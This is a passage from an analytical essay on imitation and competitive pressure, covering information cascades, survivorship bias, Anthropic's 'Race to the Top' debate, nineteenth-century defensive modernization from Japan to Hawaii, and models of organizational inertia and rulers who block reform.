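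The first firm has only its own trial to guide it. If it and the second firm both adopt the practice, the third can infer that both had favorable trials. Even if the third firm's own trial was unfavorable, the evidence is two to one for adoption, so it adopts. Because it would have adopted either way, the fourth firm can't infer the third's result from its decision and is in the same position, as is every later firm. The remaining 98 firms all adopt the practice without the others learning what their trials found.

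The first two trials are both wrong with a probability of 16 percent and both right with a probability of 36 percent. Otherwise the two decisions cancel out, and the next pair of firms starts afresh. The chance that the industry ends up adopting the worthless practice is therefore:

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) ≈ 31 percent

If the firms had pooled all 100 trials and followed the majority, they would have made this mistake only about 2 percent of the time. But no single firm has a reason to stop copying, because a firm that relied on its own trial would be wrong 40 percent of the time.

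As Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, these models predict that mass behavior will be fragile and often mistaken. In the example, everyone knows that the cascade rests on two trials, so one published trial that found the practice worthless would be enough to make the next firm rely on its own results again. In laboratory experiments with long sequences of decision-makers, few cascades last, because some people trust their own information when, under the model, they should follow the crowd.

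### Learning only from survivors

Firms in a cascade see what others did but not the results. The farmers who followed Schlag's imitation rule did better because they also saw what others had earned, and they were as likely to meet a farmer with a failed crop as one with a good harvest. Managers rarely get such a fair sample, because failed companies close or change course and few people write books about them.

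According to Krakovsky (2004), the organizational researcher Jerker Denrell argued that risky strategies tend to produce very good or very bad results, so anyone who studies only the successes will conclude that taking risks pays. He noticed this problem at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that others doubted, and Denrell reflected that someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

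Suppose 50 firms follow a cautious strategy and 50 a bold one, and each starts with 100 units of capital. Over ten years, every cautious firm grows to 150. Ten of the bold firms grow to 400, while the other 40 lose everything and close. Anyone who then studies the ten largest firms will find that all of them were bold. But the bold firms' combined capital has fallen from 5,000 to 4,000, while the cautious firms' has risen to 7,500.

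Selection favors caution here, since the cautious firms' share of all capital has risen from 50 to 65 percent, but imitation can undo this. If 40 new firms replace those that closed and copy the industry's leaders, which are bold, half of all firms will be bold again. If the cautious firms copy the leaders too, every firm will be using a strategy that on average loses a fifth of its capital every ten years.

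People make this kind of mistake even when the sample is obviously one-sided. One Useful Thing's *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning* cites an experiment in which participants bet on whether college graduates or dropouts were more likely to succeed as company founders. Among participants who had seen examples of successful graduates, 87 percent bet on graduates, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen examples of successful dropouts.

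Imitation makes firms converge faster, but on strategies that look successful, which may not be the ones that make resources grow fastest. Selection stops when all firms behave alike, so a poor strategy that every firm has copied can last until an outsider arrives with a better one.

### Giving rivals something better to copy

A competitor that expects others to copy it can try to choose what they copy. Dario Amodei has made this idea part of Anthropic's strategy and calls it the "Race to the Top." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that the term means showing that responsible practices are possible and using something like market forces to make other companies adopt them. It does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

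He describes three ways for this to happen. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors have to match them. And detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry.

Amodei's evidence comes mainly from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks those candidates to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. He accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies to lower their standards, but thinks people underestimate the pressure to raise them because it works quietly and without central direction.

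Rivals end up copying Anthropic mainly because they need researchers, and some researchers prefer employers with a certain practice. This pressure comes from dependence on a scarce resource. It differs from mimetic pressure because it can affect even a rival that is sure what works. In Heugens and Lander's analysis, that kind of dependence was associated with similar policies more than twice as strongly as imitation was. The studies they analyzed were not about AI companies and their results varied widely, but the finding gives Amodei's view some support.

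His evidence has the weakness that Denrell warned about, because he asks only people who chose Anthropic. He does not say how many candidates turned it down for higher pay or faster research elsewhere, or what their new employers learned from that. A company that becomes more interested in a practice may still never adopt it, or may adopt only the part that recruits can see. In *Customization Or Conformity?*, hospitals that adopted a standard quality program later gained legitimacy from it, but not the efficiency that early adopters had sought. A rival AI company could likewise publish a safety policy that satisfies job candidates but changes little about how it trains its models.

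Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but worries that candidates' stated reasons may mislead other companies. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, so they may praise a practice that had little to do with their decision. Other companies then overestimate how much recruits care about that practice. Mowshowitz thinks the results are usually good because the practices themselves are good. But a practice that spreads because of a false impression might not last once companies find out it doesn't help them hire.

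Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic's rivals copy its racing as well as its safety practices. To lead the industry on safety, Anthropic has to keep up in the race to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, and this drives others to race harder. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks that spreading them does not justify the extra speed. Someone who thought those standards nearly sufficient could agree that Anthropic spreads both safety practices and racing, and still support the strategy.

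Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that the strategy works better for the leading company but that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a company in second place can still push others to be safer, though less strongly. So the case for leading depends on whether the additional safety a leader can induce, compared with a close follower, is worth the additional speed. Neither writer measures the additional safety or the additional speed. Amodei points out that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and Mowshowitz replies that at other times it has not.

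A recent case shows how hard it is to tell why a practice spreads. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and in October it announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had such access. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. Amodei's theory would predict this sequence. But a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government. It may also have begun negotiating before Anthropic's announcement.

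The two arrangements also differ. Anthropic cannot veto its METR evaluators' reports, although it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The evaluators' findings, and whether they change either company's plans, will be better evidence of a race to the top than the number of companies that have let evaluators in. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators and limit the pace of AI development, so he evidently does not expect recruits and customers to bring about either on their own.

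## States that reformed to avoid conquest

In the nineteenth century, a government that fell behind Britain, France or Russia risked conquest or foreign control. Rulers from Istanbul to Honolulu responded by copying the armies, schools, laws and taxes of the states they feared. Historians call this defensive modernization.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave a general reason to expect such copying in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher authority protects states, so those that defend themselves badly suffer and may disappear. The others notice and imitate the most successful military powers. Competition therefore makes states alike by eliminating some and frightening the rest into emulation. Waltz compared states with firms but observed that states die much less often, so emulation must account for most of the similarity. In the Price equation, emulation belongs to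 the term for changes in states' own conduct.

Waltz described a tendency, and his argument leaves open how much a ruler has to copy and whether copying works.

### Japan after Perry

In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry brought American warships into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open up or risk war. Japan's leaders knew that a small British force had recently defeated China in the First Opium War (1839–42). The shogun, the most powerful lord in the country, gave in. Over the next few years his government signed treaties in which it opened ports, gave up control of tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts.

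Japan was badly organized to resist foreign powers, as Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018) explain in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*. The shogun directly ruled only 15 percent of the country. About 260 domains held most of the rest, each with its own lord, army, taxes and laws, and Japan had no national army or treasury. Satsuma and Choshu, two large southern domains, clashed with foreigners in the early 1860s, and Western ships bombarded both.

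By then, the shogun's supporters and opponents agreed that Japan had to unite. Their rivalry sped up unification, much as fear of coming second speeds up adoption in models of preemption. When the shogun's government made plans in 1866–67 to centralize power, Satsuma and Choshu feared they would lose their chance unless they acted quickly. With two other domains, they overthrew the shogun in 1868 and returned power to the emperor.

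The victors of Japan's Meiji Restoration had promised to expel the Western "barbarians", but once in office they copied Western institutions. They turned the feudal domains into prefectures, and between 1871 and 1873 they introduced a new currency, a land tax, public schools and conscription. The samurai, the hereditary warrior class that the new leaders came from, lost their monopoly on fighting. The government converted their stipends into bonds, and in 1876 it limited the wearing of swords to soldiers, police and other authorized people on duty.

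Peasants also resisted. Some who revolted in 1873 and 1874 had heard that the government was drawing people's blood and sending it along the new telegraph lines for foreigners to drink. The government made concessions, cutting the land tax from 3 to 2.5 percent of land value and compulsory schooling from eight years to three. It also executed ringleaders, and in 1877 it crushed the Satsuma Rebellion, the last and best-known samurai uprising.

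In 1894, Britain agreed to give up its separate courts in Japan from 1899, and other countries did the same. Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. By then it had defeated China, taken Taiwan and annexed Korea, so in escaping foreign pressure it had put more pressure on its neighbors.

### China's long hesitation

China's rulers had seen the danger earlier. Britain had beaten them at sea, and in 1858, while fighting Britain and France, they ceded 600,000 square kilometers to Russia to avoid a war on a second front. They also had officials who wanted change. A review of *Averting a Great Divergence*, a history of Japan's development, points out that policymakers across Asia wanted to develop their states and names the Chinese statesman Li Hongzhang as an example.

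During the Self-Strengthening Movement, which began in 1861, China built arsenals, shipyards, military academies, foreign-language schools and a few railway and telegraph lines. The reforms were mostly limited to Western weapons and military technology, whereas Japan also changed who owned land and who went to school.

In China, conservative officials called reformers traitors, and crowds attacked missionaries. The country's first working railway, 14.5 kilometers long, was dismantled in 1877 amid local unrest. The imperial court also undermined reformers it had appointed. It quietly encouraged scholars to criticize leading provincial officials because it worried about their growing power.

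Defeat by Japan in 1895 persuaded many more officials that China needed to change its institutions. In the early 1900s, the Qing court announced reforms modeled on Japan's, including provincial assemblies. When soldiers in Wuchang mutinied in 1911, those assemblies helped their provinces declare independence, and the dynasty fell a few months later. The court's reluctance to share power with the provinces had slowed reform for decades, but its fear that sharing power would threaten its rule was fairly accurate.

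### How one threat could unite Japan and divide China

Koyama and colleagues think the two countries' sizes explain much of the difference. Their model treats a country as a line that enemies can attack from either end. A government chooses where to base its forces and how strong to make them. Their strength fades with distance from the base, and their cost rises with the square of their strength. A government falls if it leaves too long a stretch unprotected or spends more than it collects.

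In their numerical example, Japan is 2 units long and China 18, each unit yields 10 in tax, and a government of strength M pays 10 + 0.1M². If the threats at both ends are serious, a single government needs a strength of:

M = average threat + 4 × length − 4.8

If two governments divide the country, each needs only an amount equal to the threat at its own end minus 1.6, but each has to pay the fixed cost of 10.

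Suppose China has long faced a threat of 20 from the northern steppe. The Western powers then bring a threat of 5 to China's coast and to both ends of Japan. After paying for defense, the governments are left with:

| | One government | Two governments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3 | −2 |
| China | −465 | 125 |

Japan can survive only by uniting, because it is too poor to pay for two governments. China could afford a single government while its only threat came from the north, because a base near that frontier needed a strength of only 18. Guarding both ends of the country from one base takes a strength of about 80, which costs 645, far more than China's revenue of 180.

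Because reform hurts some people, a government in the model can carry it out only if its strength reaches all of its territory. United Japan's already does, so any reform that raises income is worthwhile. In a divided China, neither government's strength reaches the interior. The northern one would have to spend another 156 to cover its half, and it would gain 180 if reform tripled incomes but only 45 if reform raised them by half. Chinese officials who saw the same threat could therefore disagree about whether to try Western methods, because they disagreed about how well those methods would work. Japan's victory in 1895 was evidence that the gains could be large.

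According to the model, the provinces should have had more independence than the Qing court ever allowed. The court let them keep more of their taxes and raise armies, but kept the final say on important matters. In a fuller version of the model, domestic authorities compete for territory, which Koyama and colleagues think helps explain the court's hesitation.

Koyama and colleagues built their model with China and Japan in mind, so its fit with those two cases is weak evidence for it. They find a similar contrast in the ninth century, when Viking raids helped unite England while attacks from several directions helped break up the much larger Carolingian empire. In the model, very small countries cannot pay for their defense however they are organized. They give the examples of Korea, Vietnam and Sulu, a sultanate in what is now the southern Philippines, all of which lost their independence.

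### The Ottoman Empire and the Janissaries

The Ottoman Empire began military reform half a century before Perry reached Japan. Sultan Selim III came to the throne in 1789, during a losing war against Russia and Austria. In the 1790s he created the Nizam-i Cedid, or New Order, a force with European drill and weapons and its own treasury.

The Janissaries, the old infantry corps, could see that the new army would replace them. Many of them earned a living from trades and valued the corps mainly for its pay and privileges. In May 1807, auxiliary troops in the forts along the Bosphorus rebelled against the new drill and uniforms. The Janissaries joined them, and the empire's chief religious authority approved Selim's removal. Selim disbanded the New Order army to save himself, but he lost his throne anyway, and his successor had him killed the next year.

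Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, waited until 1826 to try again. By then he had won over senior clerics and had artillery units he could trust. When the Janissaries revolted against another new force, his gunners shelled their barracks. Thousands died, and Mahmud abolished the corps.

The destruction of the Janissaries made wider reform possible, but it left the empire with few trained soldiers just before another war with Russia. In the Tanzimat, or reorganization, of 1839–1876, the government promised secure property, regular taxes and orderly conscription, and later legal equality for non-Muslims. It created new courts and schools. The period ended with a constitution, which Sultan Abdulhamid II proclaimed in December 1876 and suspended in 1878.

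The Ottoman Empire paid for part of its reforms with foreign loans. It began borrowing in 1854, and by 1875 it could no longer service the debt in full. From 1881, an administration run by its creditors collected some of its taxes, so the state no longer controlled all of its revenue. The empire survived until 1922, partly because of its reforms and partly because Britain and France had fought Russia on its behalf in the Crimean War.

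### Siam and Korea between stronger powers

In 1855, King Mongkut of Siam, now Thailand, accepted a treaty with Britain that limited import duties to 3 percent and exempted British subjects from Siamese courts. He had seen what happened to China and to neighboring Burma, and he gave up these powers without a war.

His son Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, began reforming quickly but slowed after a confrontation with the second king in 1874–75 nearly became a civil war. Over the following decades he replaced hereditary provincial rulers with salaried officials, organized the government into modern ministries, abolished slavery in stages and introduced conscription.

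These reforms did not make Siam strong enough to defeat a European power. In 1893, French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claims east of the Mekong. It ceded more land to France in 1907 and to Britain in 1909. The center of the country stayed independent, partly because Britain and France promised in 1896 to keep their forces out of it. Koyama and colleagues' model adds the threats on a country's two sides, but in Siam the two threats partly offset each other because each empire preferred a buffer to a common border.

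Korea had rival neighbors too, but they fought over it. In 1876, Japan used warships to force a treaty on Korea much like those Japan had been forced to accept. In 1881, the Korean government created a small modern army unit under a Japanese instructor. The next year, soldiers of the old army, who had gone unpaid for months, mutinied, and China sent troops to restore order. In 1884, reformers seized power with Japanese help, but Chinese troops drove them out within days.

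A Korean cabinet finally abolished slavery and hereditary rank in 1894, while Japanese troops occupied the capital. The occupation made the reforms look like a foreign project, so many Koreans resisted them. Japan took over Korea's foreign affairs in 1905, disbanded its army in 1907 and annexed it in 1910.

### Reformers that lost their independence

Other states reformed as earnestly as Japan and Siam and were still conquered. Studying only Japan and Siam would therefore repeat a mistake that Jerker Denrell warned about in business research, which is to judge a strategy only by the cases that survived.

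Egypt was the first to reform, under Muhammad Ali, who governed it for the Ottoman sultan from 1805. In 1811 he killed the leaders of the Mamluks, Egypt's old military elite. In the 1820s he conscripted peasants, hired French officers and built factories to supply his army. His forces then defeated the sultan's in 1832 and 1839. Britain and other European powers, which did not want the Ottoman Empire to collapse, intervened in 1840. They made him give up Syria, and the settlement limited his army to 18,000 men.

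Muhammad Ali's grandson Ismail borrowed heavily for railways, canals, schools and palaces. By 1876, Egypt could not pay its debts, and British and French officials took control of its finances. When Egyptian army officers led a movement against foreign control, Britain invaded in 1882 and stayed.

Madagascar's main kingdom, Merina, trained an army with British help from the 1810s, and missionaries opened schools there. After a period of hostility to foreign influence, Queen Ranavalona II adopted Protestant Christianity in 1869, and her government later reformed conscription and issued a written legal code. France invaded in 1895, losing far more men to disease than to the Malagasy army, and annexed the island the next year.

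Hawaii's kings relied more on law than on soldiers. They adopted a constitution in 1840, and in 1843 Britain and France recognized the kingdom's independence. In 1848 the kingdom began dividing the land into private property, and a law soon allowed foreigners to buy it. Sugar planters, many of them American, grew rich and powerful. In 1887, an armed group of residents forced the king to accept a constitution that took away most of his power. In 1893, a group composed mostly of American and European residents overthrew his successor, Queen Liliuokalani, while American marines stood nearby. The United States annexed the islands in 1898.

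These governments recognized the threat and copied some of what made their rivals strong. Egypt's reforms worked well enough to alarm stronger states, and its later borrowing gave foreigners a reason to intervene. Hawaii's property laws helped create the group that ended the monarchy. Copying rivals may have delayed conquest in all three countries, but it also gave foreigners new ways to gain control.

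Measuring how much reform improved a state's chances of survival requires comparing reformers with similar states that faced similar threats and did not reform. Such states were rare by the later nineteenth century, when most threatened governments had made some changes. Among the reformers, survival also depended on factors they could not control, such as distance from Europe, rivalry among the great powers and whether a stronger state wanted the territory.

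### South American armies on the German model

States also copied foreign armies to defend themselves against neighbors of similar strength. Chile defeated Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879–83) and was then surrounded by countries with grievances against it. In 1885 it hired a German officer, Emil Körner, to modernize its army.

*Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (Resende-Santos, 2007) extends Waltz's theory to explain why states imitate one another's military systems. Its chapter *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914* describes how Chile imported the Prussian army's entire system, including its weapons, conscription, officer training and general staff, which set a standard that Chile's neighbors had to match.

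The chapter *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930* recounts that Argentina relied on its old army for a decade after Chile began its military reforms, and that a lack of money did not cause the delay. In 1896 Argentina's war minister warned that the country could no longer improvise armies. Argentina hired German instructors in 1899 and introduced general conscription in 1901, a year after Chile. Peru hired French officers, while Colombia, Ecuador and Venezuela brought in Chileans to teach them what Chile had learned from Germany.

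Fear of rivals explains this sequence better than a general fashion for German methods, since the countries with the most dangerous neighbors reformed first. But prestige probably affected which army they copied, and some of the copying was shallow. The encyclopedia entry *Körner, Emil (1846–1920)* describes the Chilean army of 1910 as only superficially a copy of the Kaiser's.

Civilian governments ordered these reforms, but the reforms eventually weakened civilian authority over the military, according to the historian Andrew Kirkendall, whose review of the book appears in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Militaries* (2009). Professional armies made it harder for outsiders to overthrow a government by rebellion, but could still overthrow it themselves.

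### What reform saved

Whether defensive modernization succeeded depends on what its leaders wanted to preserve. Japan kept its independence and imperial dynasty but dismantled the domains and the samurai class within a decade of the shogun's fall. The southern lords who had gone to war to keep foreigners out lost their lands and armies to the government they had helped create. In Siam, reform gave the king more power at home than his predecessors had held and took power away from the provincial rulers. The Qing court put off changes that might have strengthened China because it expected them to weaken the dynasty.

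A foreign threat could make states more alike even when their leaders wanted to preserve their differences. Reformers could often keep a throne, a religion or a language, which did not stop them from raising taxes and armies. They found it much harder to keep private armies, hereditary military posts and local tax privileges, because these tied up money and recruits that a modern army needed.

### Did Tokugawa Japan give up the gun?

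Two centuries before Perry, Japan's rulers seemed to refuse this kind of competition. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, made the case famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to a Kirkus review that year, Perrin argued that Japanese craftsmen had improved on imported matchlocks and that guns had prevailed over swords by 1575. In his account, the Japanese then turned away from guns for more than 200 years after 1637. He concluded that a society can reverse progress in weapons.

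Historians of Japan reject much of this. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, draws on their research to show that guns remained common. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to surrender their weapons, but officials enforced the order unevenly and concentrated on who could wear swords, which marked a warrior's rank. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from animals. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. In part of the Kumamoto domain, the number of guns held by villagers rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641, a period when Perrin thought guns were disappearing.

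The authorities even returned guns to former rebels. After villagers used firearms in the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, one of the few serious revolts of the period, the local lord confiscated 324 guns from the survivors. His replacement gave them back in 1639.

The use of guns against people did decline. The shogun's government threatened to wipe out villages that used weapons in disputes over land or water. Villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one refused to renew a man's permission because it considered him selfish. Lords and villagers also seem to have informally agreed not to shoot at each other. Protesters who brought guns fired them as signals, and lords who broke the agreement risked losing their legitimacy.

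Peace explains much of Japan's restraint with guns. lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* quotes the historian Conrad Totman's verdict on Perrin's book, "Guns went out of style because war ended." It also cites the historian Peter Lorge, who argues that peace made Japan's gunpowder revolution irrelevant without reversing it.

Japan's rulers did, however, stop competing with Europe to develop better weapons. They also banned Japanese ships from traveling abroad and admitted only Chinese and Dutch ships to their main port. They could do this because they had ended the wars between domains and because, as Koyama and colleagues note, foreign threats were weak. Neither condition depended on the Japanese disliking guns. An agreement among the domains could not have stopped European navies from improving their weapons.

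After Perry arrived, the coastal domains cast cannons, bought firearms and retrained their soldiers, which strained their finances. The shogun's government started building a modern navy in its last decade and approved plans for a railway. It fell fifteen years after Perry's arrival, having begun much of the program that its successors completed.

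## Why many principals fail to switch in time

Many principals switch too late, as the shogun's government did, or not at all. Some misjudge which conduct will win. Others judge correctly but expect to lose their power if they switch, or run organizations that cannot change quickly without collapsing.

### Crude maps and small steps

A firm can look for a better strategy by making small changes and keeping those that work. This search is called backward-looking because it relies on experience. In forward-looking search, managers use their beliefs about which actions lead to which results to compare alternatives in their heads, including some far from anything they have tried. *Looking forward and looking backward* (Gavetti and Levinthal, 2000) uses computer simulations to study how the two work separately and together.

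The simulations build on the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman devised to study evolution. *Toward Formal Representations of Search Processes and Routines in Organizational Problem Solving*, by Dosi, Faillo and colleagues, explains the model in detail. An organization makes N yes-or-no choices, and the payoff from each depends on K of the others. If K is zero, improving one choice at a time always leads to the best combination. As K rises, an organization is more likely to get stuck at a combination that no single change can improve, like Alchian's grasshopper on top of its rock.

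Forward-looking organizations in the simulations have a map that covers only some of their choices. With ten yes-or-no choices, for example, there are 1,024 combinations. A map that covers three of the choices divides these into eight regions of 128 combinations each, and managers know only the average payoff in each region. They move to the region with the highest average without changing the other seven choices, then improve those seven one at a time.

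Consider a camera company with only three choices and these payoffs:

| | Slow product development | Fast product development |
|---|---|---|
| Film, profit from supplies | 6 | 5 |
| Film, profit from cameras | 4 | 3 |
| Digital, profit from supplies | 3 | 4 |
| Digital, profit from cameras | 5 | 9 |

The company starts in the top left corner, with a payoff of 6. Any single change would lower the payoff to 5, 4 or 3, so a company that learns only from small trials doesn't move. Suppose its managers have a map that distinguishes only film from digital. The film combinations average 4.5 and the digital ones 5.25, so the managers switch to digital. The payoff falls to 3 at first, but two more single changes raise it to 9.

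In Gavetti and Levinthal's simulations, organizations that combined a map with trial and error came to dominate once poor performers dropped out, most clearly where choices depended strongly on one another. Replacing the map sometimes helped, particularly after conditions changed, but the organization could lose practical knowledge it had gained under the old one.

Managers' mental map of their business can also keep a firm from switching strategy. If the camera company's managers assume that profit comes from supplies, they will compare film at 6 or 5 with digital at 3 or 4 and sensibly choose film.

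According to *Technology & Strategy*, Davies's lecture slides on Polaroid, sales at the instant photography leader grew 23 percent a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. Its managers compared the business to selling razors and blades, with the money coming from the film. They also believed that long-term research produced great products, which created their own market, so they saw little need for market research.

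Polaroid worked on digital imaging in the 1980s and had a prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992. It did not sell one until 1996, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Earlier research had blamed such failures on firms' tendency to learn only things close to what they already know. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, used Polaroid to argue that managers' understanding of their business matters too. Polaroid's managers expected to earn their money from film, which digital cameras do not use.

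Success in an old business can make such beliefs harder to correct. Dosi and colleagues describe a later model by Gavetti, in which a company opens a division in a new line of business and its managers choose the map that best fits the early results. They tend to pick one that suits the original business, and this bias grows as the two businesses differ more. Top managers also find it harder to choose well than the new division's own managers do, because results from the two divisions can support different maps.

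Inertia does not explain every failure. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) examined half a century of the company's decisions and found little inertia. Kodak went bankrupt even though it had invested heavily in research, set up separate digital units from the 1980s onward, sold several digital products and bought firms with promising technology. Hindsight also does not show what managers could have known. *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches* (Dobrev, Kim and Carroll, 2003) points out that researchers may be able to identify attractive market positions that firms could not recognize at the time.

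Expecting a recovery can delay the search for a better strategy. *Determinants of Firms' Backward- and Forward-Looking R&D Search Behavior* studied manufacturers' research spending from 1980 to 2001. Firms that had missed their performance targets increased this spending if they expected to miss them again, but cut it if they expected to recover. A firm that wrongly expects a recovery may therefore search less for alternatives when it most needs them.

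Better advice could correct some of these mistakes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, predicts that truthful AI advisers will help leaders coordinate. But good advice may also strengthen a leader's resistance to a reform, if the adviser correctly tells them that it will make the country richer but that they will lose their position.

### Rulers who would lose by the change

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models a ruler who understands that a new technology or institution would raise output but blocks it because it would disrupt the arrangements that keep the ruler in power. The change may enrich rival groups or cause unrest in places where the ruler has no troops.

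In each period of the model, the ruler decides whether to reform, which would multiply output by α. Citizens then learn how costly it would be to replace the ruler and decide whether to do so. They know that any new ruler would reform, so keeping one who has blocked reform costs them the gain of α − 1. The ruler's chances of keeping power are:

After reforming: ½ + μ

After blocking: ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

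If either formula gives more than 1 or less than 0, the chance is 1 or 0. Here μ measures the ruler's advantage over challengers after a reform, and γ, which is at least 1, is how many times larger that advantage is if nothing changes. Staying in power is worth α times as much after a reform, because the ruler taxes a larger output. The ruler therefore reforms if:

α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

Suppose a reform raises output by 10 percent and γ is 3. In the table, the value of reforming is the chance of keeping power multiplied by 1.1, and the value of blocking is the chance of keeping power.

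| Ruler's position | Keeps power after reforming | Keeps power after blocking | Value of reforming | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly contested (μ = 0.02) | 52% | 46% | 0.57 | Reform |
| Partly secure (μ = 0.2) | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | Block |
| Very secure (μ = 0.45) | 95% | 100% | 1.05 | Reform |

A ruler who faces strong competition reforms because citizens would otherwise be more likely to choose someone who will. A very secure ruler also reforms, giving up a little safety for a larger income. Only a partly secure ruler has a strong position that reform would seriously weaken.

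This ruler would accept a reform that raised output by half, because blocking it would leave only a 60 percent chance of keeping power, and reforming would be worth more. Rents that do not grow with the economy make rulers less willing to reform. If half the value of ruling came from such rents, the 10 percent reform would raise that value by only 5 percent, and even the very secure ruler would block it.

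Citizens could in principle share the gains with a ruler who agreed to step aside, but once the ruler has lost power, nothing obliges them to keep paying. This is why Acemoglu and Robinson think a group's fear of losing power matters more than its fear of losing money. A group that kept power could use it to claim part of the gains. They compare the ruler's reluctance to that of a firm whose new product would undercut its existing ones.

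The main examples come from nineteenth-century Europe. Russia's rulers at first opposed industry and even railways, and Austria-Hungary's rulers feared that railways would bring revolution. On an index of industrialization per person, Germany rose from 8 in 1800 to 85 in 1913, while Austria-Hungary rose from 7 to 32 and Russia from 6 to 20. The Russian rulers' fears were reasonable, since unrest in the cities contributed to the revolution of 1905 when the country did industrialize.

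Acemoglu and Robinson classify the landed elites of Britain and Germany as very secure, those of Russia and Austria-Hungary as partly secure, and the political elite of the United States as strongly contested. These labels fit their model but do not test it, because in the model both very secure and strongly contested rulers reform. Without a separate measure of security, the model can fit almost any country that industrialized.

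A foreign threat makes blocking reform more dangerous. Suppose the partly secure ruler faces a 25 percent chance of conquest without the reform and none with it. The chance of keeping power after blocking falls to 75 percent, so reforming, at 0.77, becomes the better choice. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Russia's defeat in the Crimean War and Perry's arrival in Japan changed elites' attitudes. But they also think the defeat weakened the Russian monarchy at home. In the model, a ruler who would have reformed can choose to block after becoming less secure, which resembles the Qing court's dilemma after its defeats.

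Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could make rulers depend less on soldiers and taxpayers. That should make rulers harder to remove, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model very secure rulers have little reason to block new technology. AI could therefore make rulers less likely to resist change, while leaving citizens with less power over them. It would do less to overcome resistance from groups below the ruler, like the Janissaries, who blocked a sultan's reform as long as he depended on them.

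### Organizations that cannot change safely

Leaders who see which strategy is winning and want to adopt it still have to change their organization. In 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that selection itself makes this difficult. Customers, lenders and governments prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they have done. Organizations become reliable by repeating the same routines, which also makes them hard to change. The organizations that survive competition therefore tend to have what they called structural inertia, meaning that they change more slowly than their surroundings.

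Changing an organization's goals, lines of authority, basic technology or market can also destroy the reliability that helped it survive. An old organization then faces some of the risks of a new one, which has not yet built working routines and relationships. Hannan and Freeman concluded that industries change mainly because new organizations replace old ones.

In *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, Dollimore (2013) considers that account incomplete because it leaves out what firms learn during their lives and doesn't explain how new organizations acquire the solutions that worked for earlier ones.

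*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (Hannan, Polos and Carroll, 2002) presents a formal theory of why change is risky for organizations. Altering one part of an organization can force changes in others, which takes time and distracts people from their ordinary work. The theory implies that more significant changes raise an organization's risk of death more, and that the risk grows the longer the reorganization lasts.

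Suppose 5 percent of the firms in an industry fail each year. A new strategy would reduce a firm's annual risk of failure to 2 percent, but only after a reorganization during which the risk is 15 percent a year. If reorganization takes three years, only 61 of every 100 firms that switch survive those years, compared with 86 of every 100 that don't. Anyone who looked at the industry then would conclude that switching had been a mistake. The switchers' survival rate overtakes the others' about 14 years after the switch begins, or in less than five years if reorganization takes only one.

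Tests of Hannan and Freeman's theory have given it mixed support. A 1993 study of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over almost two centuries, by Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett, found that change raised a newspaper's risk of failure, but that the added risk declined with time. An earlier study of voluntary social service organizations in Toronto, by Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker, found that changes to core features fit the theory's prediction better than changes to peripheral ones, which were more often helpful. Such comparisons may exaggerate the danger of change, because organizations already in trouble have more reason to change.

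Levinthal's 1997 simulations, which Dosi and colleagues summarize, show how inertia can matter even if changing carries no extra risk. He let organizations settle on good combinations of choices, then altered the payoff from one choice. When choices were independent, every established organization survived because each was at most one change away from the new best combination. The more the choices depended on one another, the more organizations died. A firm with interdependent choices would have to change several at once, and small trials would not show which ones.

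Poor foresight makes selection favor inertia even more strongly. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III* derives this result formally and predicts that, among organizations of the same age, the typical survivor becomes more resistant to change over time. Leaders who cannot tell how far a reform will spread through their organization will start some reforms they would have avoided had they foreseen the consequences. Firms that resist change are then more likely to survive. As competition removes the firms that change more readily, the population can lose its ability to switch, even though competition also makes switching valuable.

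### Unequal growth when most owners don't switch

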